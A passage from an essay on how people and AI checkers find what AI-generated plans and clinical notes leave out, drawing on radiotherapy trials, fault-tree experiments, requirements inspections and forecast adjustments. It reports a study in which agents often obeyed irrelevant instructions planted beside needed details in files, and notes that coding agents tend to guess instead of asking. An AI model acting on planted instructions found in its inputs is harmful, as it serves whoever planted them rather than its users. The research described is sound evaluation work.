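The researchers attribute the fall from 83% to 61% mainly to a "change in the perception and preference of the treating physician". Another possible explanation is that physicians with a patient in their care had information about the case that the machine lacked, and that some of its plans were wrong for those patients. In that case, the fall would measure the value of reviewers' context.

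The acceptability ratings support the researchers' explanation. If hidden facts had made many of the machine's plans unsuitable, physicians should have rated those plans unacceptable. But the share of plans rated acceptable fell by only 6 percentage points, while the share selected fell by 22, so most of the drop in selection must involve plans that physicians would have been willing to use. According to the university, the treating physicians made the choices in both groups, so they should have known something about the earlier patients too.

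Purdie says in Borfitz (2021), *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the one that looked more like those they had used before. This would explain how physicians could favour one kind of plan even though nobody had labelled them. A physician who has seen many patients do well after one pattern of dose has some reason to prefer it when the plans are otherwise similar, so the preference need not be prejudice against machines.

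Context could still explain part of the fall. A fact about a patient can make one of two acceptable plans better than the other, and physicians may have read the notes more carefully when the choice counted. The two groups also consisted of different patients. It would help to know why the physicians made each choice and whether they mentioned anything that the scan and the outlines did not show.

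Physicians also differ greatly in which plans they prefer. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, two radiation oncologists almost never preferred the machine's plans and two others often did. With differences that large, a change of reviewers alone could produce a sizeable fall.

Other studies have had mixed results. Harms says that several prospective studies, which follow patients as they come in for treatment, have found physicians' preference for AI plans a few percentage points lower in the clinic than in earlier tests. In the same debate, the physicist Carlos Cardenas cites a blinded study by Hansen and others that predates the Toronto trial. Clinicians in that study chose the automated plan for 29 of 30 patients with head and neck cancer. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* reports that physicians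 usually preferred automated head and neck plans in testing. It also reports that the lower doses to healthy organs persisted across 1,000 consecutive patients, though this doesn't show which plans reviewers would have chosen. Approval evidently does not always fall as much as it did in Toronto.

Missing context is a more plausible explanation for the results of a study from Heidelberg. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, produced a conventional and a fully automated plan for each of 22 patients about to start treatment. Automated planning took 9 minutes instead of 87. Physicians who did not know which plan was which rated 86% of the automated plans acceptable, the same share as in Toronto. But they chose the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated one for 4, called the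 plans equivalent for 6, and rejected both for 1.

The main reason was that the automated targets were smaller, with a median volume of 54 cubic centimetres compared with 68 for the conventional targets. The software had only the planning CT scan, while the people who drew the conventional targets could also use magnetic resonance images for 10 of the patients and a PET scan, which shows where cancer cells are active, for 5. For those patients, the context missing from the software was clearly existing data that it had not read, like the ground-level images that Claude lacked on Mars.

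Neugebauer and colleagues think the extra images probably explain some of the difference in size, along with differences in how people and software draw outlines. They caution that a smaller target is not necessarily worse. Comparing patients who had extra images with those who had none would help show how much the images mattered. The study had no simulated stage, so it cannot show whether physicians became stricter because the patients were real.

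Some omissions had a simpler cause. The software could not outline the small bowel or the lower colon, and in eight patients one of these lay close enough to the target that somebody had to add it by hand before judging the dose. In these cases the reviewers needed to know which organs the software could not outline, rather than anything unusual about the patient.

Reviewers also change plans that have no evident fault. Harms cites a breast cancer study by Bakx and others in which 37 of 50 automated plans (74%) met every dose goal, and small manual adjustments raised the share to 86%. The planners also adjusted 35% of the plans that already met every goal. Harms regards these changes as the qualitative judgement that dose figures leave out. Cardenas sees them as a source of needless variation, and cites a study in which three physicians looked for organs that a plan should have spared better.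 Of the organs flagged, 83% were flagged by only one physician. Each physician may have noticed real problems that the others missed, or most of the requests may have been a matter of taste. Agreement between reviewers cannot show which explanation is right, because a reviewer who alone knew something relevant about a patient would also be the only one to object.

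## Who notices what is missing from a plan

If physicians reviewing the same radiotherapy plan mostly flag different organs, the choice of reviewer matters. Choosing a reviewer to find omissions is harder, because nothing on the page shows where to look. In 1978, psychologists tested whether people notice gaps in a diagram of reasons a car fails to start. Software researchers later compared reviewers of requirements documents, in which omissions are a standard type of defect. None of these experiments used AI-generated plans.

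### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Engineers use them to estimate risks, for example in nuclear reactors. In a 1978 study reprinted in 2012 as *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree is missing branches. Their full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

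*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the wording of the task. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch of the tree caused. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six main branches. The instructions warned everyone that the branches shown probably did not cover all the possibilities.

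Deleting branches from the diagram doesn't change how often cars fail for those reasons, so those failures should move to "all other problems". People with the full tree put 19.5% of failures under the starting system, 14.4% under ignition, 5.1% under mischief and 7.8% under other problems. People who saw the tree without the first three branches should have put the sum of all four, 46.8%, under other problems, but they put only 14.0% there.

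| Group and branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | What it should have become | What it became | Part of the missing share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column divides the actual rise in "other" by the rise that should have happened. People assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The first group, for example, assigned 43.2% to the battery, compared with 26.4% in the group with the full tree.

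The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. The figures suggest this is a little harsh. Given the same pruned tree, the mechanics accounted for 41% of the missing share and the students for 16%. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain, because only 16 of them saw the pruned tree and 13 the full one. They still failed to account for more than half of what was missing, even though they dealt with the subject every day.

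In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. A plan that lists few risks might seem safer than one that lists many, even if it is only less complete. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches instead of one. If a plan for a software change has three headings about the database and none about the network, a reviewer may worry too much about the database and too little about the network.

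### Why people overlook the missing causes

Researchers have considered three explanations for the error. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The words "ignition system" remind people of faulty spark plugs, while "all other problems" brings no particular fault to mind. The second is ambiguity. If the starting-system branch is gone, someone might reasonably put a corroded connection under the battery, so part of the apparent error may come from sorting causes differently. The third is credibility, people's trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

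*An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) found the same error among experienced hospitality managers. The error shrank when the managers generated more causes themselves, as availability would predict.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the error. The researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted those causes. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity added to it. Credibility explained none of the error, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain.

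If the same holds for plans, telling reviewers to be more sceptical will not help much, because distrusting a plan does not bring the missing item to mind. But credibility may matter more for a plan than for a diagram about cars. For instance, He and colleagues suspected that plausible plans had misled their participants.

Asking reviewers for more missing items can also backfire. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who generated more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who generated fewer. Thinking of many causes felt difficult, and people apparently took this as a sign that few others existed. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy the causes were to recall, while people who knew more relied on the causes themselves.

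This seems to conflict with the result for the hospitality managers, but the managers knew their business, so they had real causes to recall. A novice who struggles to list ten gaps in a plan may conclude that it is nearly complete, so it might be better to ask for only two or three.

In the same paper, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Together with the mechanics' results, this suggests that expertise helps people allow for omissions but does not make them reliable at it.

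### Using a list and checking it

Like plan review, the fault-tree task requires people to supply what a list lacks. It also shows that a general warning about missing items is not enough.

However, the researchers did not ask anyone to find the missing branches. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Patrick Graydon objected that the participants had used the trees as an aid to another task, not as sceptical critics. Matthew Squair, an engineer who had cited the experiments as a warning about safety reviews, replied that the experts had been asked to review the tree. The published instructions support Graydon: participants were instructed to examine the diagram carefully and then estimate percentages.

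Squair's other evidence came from real reviews. Greenwell and colleagues had examined three safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One was for a nuclear waste site and two were for changes to European airspace, and all three omitted evidence. Squair pointed out that regulators had presumably reviewed them before publication. This shows that omissions can survive an explicit review, but three cases cannot show how often reviewers catch them.

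The score in the fault-tree task also does not measure how useful a person's review would be. Someone could correctly put 47% under "other" without being able to name any missing cause, and a planner could not use that answer. A mechanic who scored badly might still point out the missing ignition branch if asked. The task does not measure false alarms either.

Most of the missing causes were also common knowledge. Many drivers know that cars have ignition systems and needed only a reminder, which would not have helped a software developer who had never heard of the forbidden network connection. The experiments therefore show that people can fail to use context they have, which is a separate problem from not having it.

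### Who finds defects in software requirements

Before anyone builds a program, a requirements document describes what it should do. Inspectors check the document for wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent statements and for missing requirements. They know that finding defects is their job, unlike the people in the fault-tree experiments.

Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, ran a controlled inspection with more than 70 professionals at Microsoft. Inspectors whose degrees were in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than those with computer science degrees. A master's degree or doctorate made no significant difference, and neither did earlier industrial experience. The only type of experience that helped significantly was writing requirements.

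In *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, Albayrak and Carver (2014) repeated the study with 69 developers at three companies in Turkey. Developers with degrees related to software engineering again found fewer defects. This time experience affected the results, as did English proficiency and employer.

The result for degrees is more convincing because it appeared in two countries. But nobody can assign degrees at random, and someone who joins a software company with a degree in another subject may write better, or may have had to be unusually capable to get the job. The results also cover all kinds of defects, and an inspector who is good at spotting contradictions may not be good at spotting omissions.

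Having experience writing requirements helps inspectors because they know what such documents normally contain and can check a new one against that knowledge. Years in the industry do not necessarily teach this, which may be why general experience is a poor guide to how well someone inspects. Experience also made no visible difference to the physicists' margin checks, though there were only five physicists.

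For plans written by coding agents, this suggests choosing a reviewer who has planned similar changes over one who is merely senior. That is an extrapolation, because the inspectors read requirements documents, not AI-written plans.

### Useful ignorance

An expert can take something so much for granted that they don't notice when it is missing. Daniel Berry, a software engineering researcher, noticed that he did better than he expected when he helped write requirements in two fields he knew little about. In *Importance of Ignorance* (2012), he argues that every requirements team needs at least one person who is ignorant of the field but good at computing and language, as well as at least one expert supplied by the client.

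A newcomer asks questions that an expert would find too obvious to ask, and the expert answers them. In the earlier example of the bookmark manager, a newcomer who had never seen the company's contracts could still have asked, "Is there any rule about how long we can keep deleted data?" Someone else would have had to supply the 14-day limit. Newcomers may therefore help draw out unwritten knowledge, but only if someone who has it is there to answer.

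Berry later learned that a participant named Burkinshaw had made the same observation at a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering. Burkinshaw advised giving the documentation to an "intelligent ignoramus", who would find "many 'holes' where essential information has been omitted". He added that intelligent people do not stay ignorant for long, so teams should treat ignorance as a precious resource.

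In *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, Mehrotra and Berry surveyed software managers about which tasks benefit from ignorance of the field. The managers thought inspecting requirements takes knowledge of the field but also benefits from ignorance of it. This is only opinion, though it comes from people who have watched many newcomers at work.

Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested the idea with 40 teams of three students. Each team had half an hour to suggest requirements for a word processor that handles both left-to-right and right-to-left writing. Students who could read a language such as Persian, Hebrew or Arabic generally knew the problem already, unlike the others. Every team first had a half-hour lesson on the subject, so even the newcomers knew something about it. Evaluators judged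 whether each idea was relevant, feasible and innovative without knowing which team had produced it.

| Newcomers in the team | Median feasible ideas | Average feasible ideas | Average number of members with a computer science background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1.75 | 5.05 | 1.0 |
| 1 of 3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 of 3 | 4.5 | 6.35 | 3.0 |

The medians rose with the number of newcomers, but the differences were not statistically significant. The averages did not follow the same pattern, partly because one very productive team without newcomers raised the average in the first row. On both measures, the best teams consisted entirely of newcomers, contrary to what Berry's case for mixing newcomers and experts predicts.

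As the last column shows, teams with more newcomers also had more members trained in computing, and educational background did have a significant effect. The experiment therefore cannot cleanly separate the benefit of not knowing the field from the benefit of knowing computing. After their first 20 teams, Niknafs and Berry reported that mixed teams did better, but the combined analysis of all 40 did not support this. Their paper nevertheless concludes that adding a newcomer with a computing background improves a team, which goes further than the main test allows. In a thesis of the same title, Niknafs (2014) calls the experiments "not conclusive" but also reports an industrial case study that agreed with them.

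Computing students did better in Niknafs and Berry's study, whereas computing graduates did worse in Carver and colleagues' study at Microsoft. These results on education need not conflict, because the tasks differed. Niknafs and Berry counted an idea as feasible only if someone could implement it, which favours people who understand software, while inspectors at Microsoft had to find defects in a document somebody else had written. "Outsider" also means something different in each study, because a person without a computing degree can still know a great deal about the business a program is for.

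Suggesting requirements is similar to finding omissions, since both mean thinking of items that are not on the page. However, the students had no document to check, so nobody measured how many gaps they would have found in one. Niknafs and Berry leave inspection to future work. The case for an outside reviewer is therefore plausible but unproven. Trying one takes little effort, at least if the outsider can ask questions but not veto the plan.

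### Reading as the person who has to use the plan

In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads a document as someone who will use it, typically a user, designer or tester, and does some of that person's work. An inspector reading as a tester drafts test cases, and one reading as a designer sketches a design.

Suppose a program is required to erase old bookmarks. An ordinary reader may see nothing wrong with this requirement, but a reader who tries to write a test for it has to decide how old the test bookmark should be, and finds that the document does not specify an age. The omission is much easier to notice when the reader needs the missing detail to finish a task.

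Different roles could also help a team find different defects. If three inspectors each find 40% of the defects independently, together they find about 78% (1 − 0.6³). If they all find the same defects, the team finds only 40%.

The evidence for the method is mixed. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection in UML Design Documents*, compared it with checklists in an experiment with 18 practitioners. Teams using perspectives found more defects, with less effort per defect. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, divided 30 students among the roles of user, designer and tester, and saw no significant difference in how many defects each role found, or in which defects. If roles help, it may be because they make people work with the document rather than because each role notices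 different defects.

Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, notes that inspectors' performance varies widely even when they use the same technique. Carver also reports earlier data suggesting that detailed instructions help inexperienced inspectors but hinder experienced ones. *Investigating the Interaction Between Inspection Process Specificity and Software Development Experience* (2003) describes a test of this idea. Inspectors with different levels of experience used either a more or a less detailed version of perspective-based reading, and the groups differed very little. A team cannot yet expect much improvement from matching instructions to its reviewers' experience.

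Because these experiments assigned roles to people, they do not show what the person who will carry out a plan would notice. That person could notice more. For example, a student reading as a tester can ask how old a bookmark must be, but a company's real tester may also know that the test server deletes its data every night.

Slovic and colleagues list some practical oversights in experts' risk assessments. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. Someone laying or inspecting the cables was arguably better placed to notice how close they were than someone reading a diagram that showed the systems as separate. This judgment benefits from hindsight, and the example does not show that the electricians would have spoken up.

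Coding agents complicate this choice because they often carry out the plan themselves. The nearest human equivalents are the people who will deploy, operate or maintain the result. It would make sense to ask them to review the parts that will affect their work, but none of the studies tested this.

### Drafting first and imagining failure

A reviewer could also sketch a plan before reading the machine's. One reason to do this first is that people in the fault-tree experiments attributed the missing causes' share of failures to the branches they could see. A reviewer who might never think of network rules while reading the machine's plan will notice that they are missing if "check the network rules" is already in the sketch.

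The evidence for drafting first is indirect. It comes mainly from the managers who did better after generating causes and the inspectors who benefited from having written requirements. None of these studies compared people who drafted their own plan with people who only read someone else's. Some evidence supports the opposite order, since the developers Kumar and colleagues observed supplied project knowledge more often once they had a change to react to.

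Before reading a plan, a reviewer can list the four or five things it must respect, then compare the list with the plan and add whatever the plan brings to mind. Writing the list takes a few minutes, while writing a full plan would take up much of the time that the planner saves. Four or five items are also easier to recall than a longer list would be.

Another technique, prospective hindsight, asks people to imagine that something has already happened and to explain why. A reviewer might imagine that the team deployed the change last week and it failed. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) studied how people explain past and future events, some described as certain and others as possible. People gave longer explanations, with more reasons, for events they took to be certain. Whether the event was past or future mattered much less.

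The researchers in this study measured how many reasons people gave for a failure and what kind they were. They did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so the extra reasons might include false alarms as well as real omissions. Nobody in the study was reviewing a plan. Writers on management still often cite it as evidence that the technique makes people better at identifying the correct reasons for a failure.

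To test this directly, researchers would give reviewers AI-generated plans, some complete and others with a necessary step removed. Some reviewers would only read the plan, while others would first list what it needed or imagine that it had failed. The researchers would need to count false alarms. They would also need to include reviewers who know the project, because an outsider's question or an imagined failure is supposed to draw out what insiders know.

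## Whether automated checkers can find omissions

A team without a suitable reviewer might ask a second AI model to look for what a plan leaves out. The most detailed evidence on whether this could work comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes that doctors sign. These notes are records rather than plans, but their omissions are easier to study because researchers can compare each note with a transcript of what the doctor and patient said.

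Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language models can find omissions when they have both the note and the transcript. They did the work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools for AI, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have published the test notes, the prompts and most of the models' answers. They also report that Composo's own commercial checker, whose prompt told the model that omissions were not errors, was barely better than chance at finding them.

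Scribes leave things out, but estimates of how often vary widely. For *One note in three* (2026), the same team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. This difference may come from how errors were checked rather than from the scribes. When the team told the verifying model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

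### Building a note with a known gap

Fox and colleagues made each test pair from the transcript of an acted or scripted consultation. A model listed the facts that the transcript established, without seeing any note, and other models audited the list. The team then had models repair a reference note until it matched the list, which gave them the clean note. To make the flawed version, they removed one fact, such as the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and had models from different companies check the removal.

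The researchers could not treat doctors' own notes as the correct answer, because when they used models to audit 98 of them, every one differed materially from its transcript. Removing a fact from a note was also hard, because the same fact can appear in several places. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the check. In most of the others, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

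The main evaluation used 293 omission pairs and 202 commission pairs, in which the flawed note contained something added or altered. The checker scored the two notes in a pair separately. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score, plus half the share of ties, so guessing gives 0.5. One checker, for example, scored the flawed note lower in 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%:

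0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585

### Added facts and missing facts

The researchers tried eight versions of the checker, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. Some versions checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked that the note was complete. Each version gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and answered either once or eight times.

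For added or altered content, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. For omissions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

Even these scores overstate how well the checkers would work in a clinic, where nobody has a clean version of the same note to compare with. When judging notes one at a time, the two most sensitive versions flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

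The result depends partly on the model and its settings. On a smaller set of notes, a plain checker's score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 when the team let it reason at length, but its score for commissions also rose, so the gap did not close. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cannot run with reasoning fully off, scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions in the two versions the team tried, and at least 0.95 on commissions. The better version flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and only 2% of clean ones, which no version using GPT-5.4 had matched. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

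Models have the same weakness outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, the models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deletions. An ordinary file-comparison program would have found every deletion, so the models had all the information they needed. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that language models work by attending to pieces of text, and there is no text to attend to in a gap. The models did much better when the researchers marked each deletion, but a reviewer who could place the markers would already know what was missing. The benchmark results, from June 2025, predate the models that Fox and colleagues used.

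Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review answer keys with planted errors. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After allowing for false alarms on correct keys, they detected so few missing items that the result could have been chance. Most of the models were open ones, such as Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral, answering without reasoning.

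Chen and colleagues also gave newer models time to reason, but tested them on writing complete sets rather than reviewing them. When a simple rule defined the set, such as "words with a double letter", GPT-5.1 became almost as good at listing every member as at judging single items. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing software tests, where the model has to work out from a description what counts as correct. Plans are more like software tests, because no simple rule defines everything a plan should contain.

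### Turning the gap into a list of questions

A checker that asks "is anything missing?" has nowhere to start. Fox and colleagues' own method replaces that question with many small ones:

1. One model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
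3. The checker reads the note and decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A model looks again for the absent facts, and can overrule the checker only by quoting the words in the note that state them.
5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This method detected 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. It also identifies the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, so a doctor can look for that instead of rereading the whole note.

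The team first tried averaging the answers into a coverage score, but one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. On a smaller set of notes, they found 7.6% of omissions using the average and 20.6% by flagging any absent critical fact, with the same number of false alarms.

Giving an ordinary checker the list, but still asking for one overall score, raised its paired discrimination only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler form of the method, with a separate answer for each fact, reached 0.79.

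The second method uses a single prompt, which an automated optimiser wrote by repeatedly revising an earlier one. The model lists the transcript's important facts, then checks the note for each. With a large allowance for reasoning, and a rule that flags any note scored below 10 out of 10, the method found 36.9% of the flawed notes with 6.2% false alarms. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the first method.

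| Checker | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary checker | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Most sensitive ordinary checker | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check of each fact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first method is poor at detecting commissions, because adding an invented fact to the note does not remove a real one. A clinic using this method would need another checker for commissions.

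Fox and colleagues regard the two methods as independent evidence that listing facts is what helps, but the evidence from the single prompt is weaker than they suggest. On the smaller set, a plain prompt with the same reasoning allowance separated flawed notes from clean ones equally well (0.67), and the team did not test whether the same flagging rule would have worked with that prompt. The plain Gemini checker, which was not told to list anything, found 44.9% of omissions at a 9.6% false alarm rate when the researchers chose the threshold afterwards. Some of the single prompt's performance may therefore come from the model's reasoning rather than the list.

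The case for the first method is stronger, but this method repeats the steps that built the benchmark and uses the same model to list the facts, so it may only be good at finding facts that this model tends to notice. The researchers reply that a cruder method, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, scored 0.82 on omissions. They also had the original model list the facts in scripted consultations, and it recovered 646 of the 650 that human authors had written down. These results answer much of the objection, but the researchers acknowledge that no independent clinicians have labelled the omissions.

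The thresholds did not carry over to notes from real scribes. On 261 of these, the first method flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes in which the earlier census had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed or excluded because its criteria were too strict. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A team adopting such a checker would have to set the threshold using its own material.

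### Facts that the note states twice

In 57 of the omission pairs, the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section while the doctor's conclusions still refer to it. The first method flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged 4 (7%), about the same rate as for clean notes.

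The checkers were arguably right, because the fact is still in the note, but Fox and colleagues point out that the surviving statement was nearly always under a different heading, where someone reading only the examination section would not see it. They suggest checking each section separately, but have not tried it.

These are probably the least harmful omissions in the set. Excluding them raises the first method's detection rate from 24.6% to about 31% and the single prompt's from 36.9% to about 44%, so both still miss more than half of the remaining omissions.

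### What physicians catch

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and had physicians review the replies. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. Unlike the models, the physicians did not do much worse on omissions than on other errors.

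This might mean that physicians compare a draft with their own idea of a good reply, and so notice gaps as readily as mistakes, or that they read quickly and missed most errors of both kinds. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot. People in the fault-tree experiments allowed too little for the missing branches.

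The physicians detected omissions at close to the same rate as Fox and colleagues' two methods, but the tasks differed, and the physicians did not have the source document. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and another in which radiologists looked for words missing from reports, which is easier, and found an average of 61.8%. Fox and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for any of these reviewers, so we cannot tell from these figures whether people or models are better at distinguishing complete texts from incomplete ones.

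### Facts that no source contains

Listing facts works for clinical notes because the checker can read the transcript, which contains the missing fact. For a software plan, the checker could be given the other team's wiki, which contained the network rule that the agent in an earlier example had overlooked. This might even be easier than checking a note, because a plan doesn't have to restate the wiki, so the checker would only have to check whether the plan follows each rule. A forbidden connection would then be a contradiction between two texts, which models are good at finding. This is a conjecture, since Fox and colleagues tested only notes.

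A wiki is also much longer than a transcript, and most of it has nothing to do with the plan. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, studied how well agents pick out the part that matters. They removed a necessary detail from the instructions for a computing task and put it in a file or command output that an agent would naturally come across. In attempts where they saw the detail, the ten agents completed 57% to 85% of the tasks they could normally do. Some failures were probably due to chance, since an agent that solves a task once may not solve it again.

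The researchers placed an irrelevant instruction beside each detail. The GPT-5.5 agent made the best use of the details but ignored the irrelevant instruction only 27% of the time, compared with 94% for the Claude Opus 4.7 agent. Giving a model access to unread data can therefore help, but the model still has to filter out what is irrelevant.

No amount of access helps a checker if only a colleague knows the rule. Fox and colleagues' benchmark excludes such cases by design, because it only includes omissions of information that the transcript establishes. If a doctor forgets to ask whether the patient has a pacemaker, a note that does not mention one counts as complete.

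However, a model can flag a possible gap without a document that reveals it. A model trained on many plans could list what they usually need, such as permission for a network connection or a limit on how long to keep deleted data. Like a good checklist, this would probably catch some omissions that no source reveals.

It would also produce false alarms, because sound plans leave out many things they could mention. When Fox and colleagues checked notes and flagged any absent fact graded as critical or supporting, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms also rose, to 35.7%. The cruder method, which required every note to contain about 62 facts, flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

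Keeping the list short requires judging which items matter, and models do not judge this consistently on their own. When two models graded the same facts without a written standard, they agreed only slightly more than chance (kappa 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written standard, two graders reached 0.66, though some of the models and facts were different. Someone who knows the work has to write that standard, or at least approve it.

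### Whether models ask

A model can ask a person about a possible gap, and the answer may contain knowledge that nobody had written down. Asking helped a great deal in the freelance software tasks described earlier, but the researchers had told the agents to ask.

Ji and colleagues found that coding agents, left to themselves, often guess instead of asking. There are signs of the same habit in medicine. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a model drafts a reply from a patient's message and a summary of the health record. It can learn anything else only by asking, which is easy to do in a reply the patient is about to read. Yet Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient messages in which AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions.

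These findings concern what models do by default, which a team can change with an instruction. Getting a useful answer is harder, because the question has to be specific and the person has to know the answer. "Is there anything else I should know?" puts the developer in the same position as the checker that asks whether anything is missing. "Does the network allow this service to connect to that one?" is much better, and an agent could well think of it from general experience. But if a network rule blocks the connection, a developer who has run into the rule will say no, while one who has never heard of it may say yes, and the plan will then list a false assumption as confirmed.

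## When human changes to forecasts and delivery routes help

A person who knows something that the planner does not can still make the plan worse by acting on it. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared human judgement with statistical formulas, gave an example of when acting on such knowledge is right, and researchers still use it. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Even a good formula may miss this, because broken legs are too rare to show up in its data. The broken leg is also easy to check, and it clearly means that he won't go.

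The usual objection, which Meehl shared, is that people treat too many facts as broken legs. Suppose the formula predicts a visit on 100 evenings. The professor goes on 90 of them, and a broken leg explains two of the ten absences. A friend who overrides the formula only on those two evenings is right 92 times. If the friend also overrides it on ten other evenings because the professor sounded tired, and tiredness makes no difference, the friend is right only about 84 times. Even if tiredness doubled the professor's chance of staying at home, from 10% to 20%, he would probably still go. A fact justifies reversing a yes-or-no prediction only if it moves the probability past 50%, and few facts change it that much.

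### Adjusting sales forecasts

Supply-chain companies use software to forecast demand for each product from past sales, and staff change the forecast if they know, for example, that a promotion is coming. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual demand. At three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve it more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

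The four companies, all based in Britain, were a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. According to an earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the retailer supplied 84% of the forecasts, and its staff changed only about one in ten. Staff at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of theirs. The findings about manufacturers therefore come from about 7,400 changed forecasts, still a large sample.

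If the software forecasts 600 units and the company sells 650, raising the forecast to any figure between 600 and 700 brings it closer to the truth. A change helps, in other words, if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should have been. The working paper gives these results for the manufacturers, with errors as a percentage of actual sales:

| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
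|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% |
| Right direction, too large | 32% | 25% |
| Right direction, too small | 34% | 47% |
| Mean error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |

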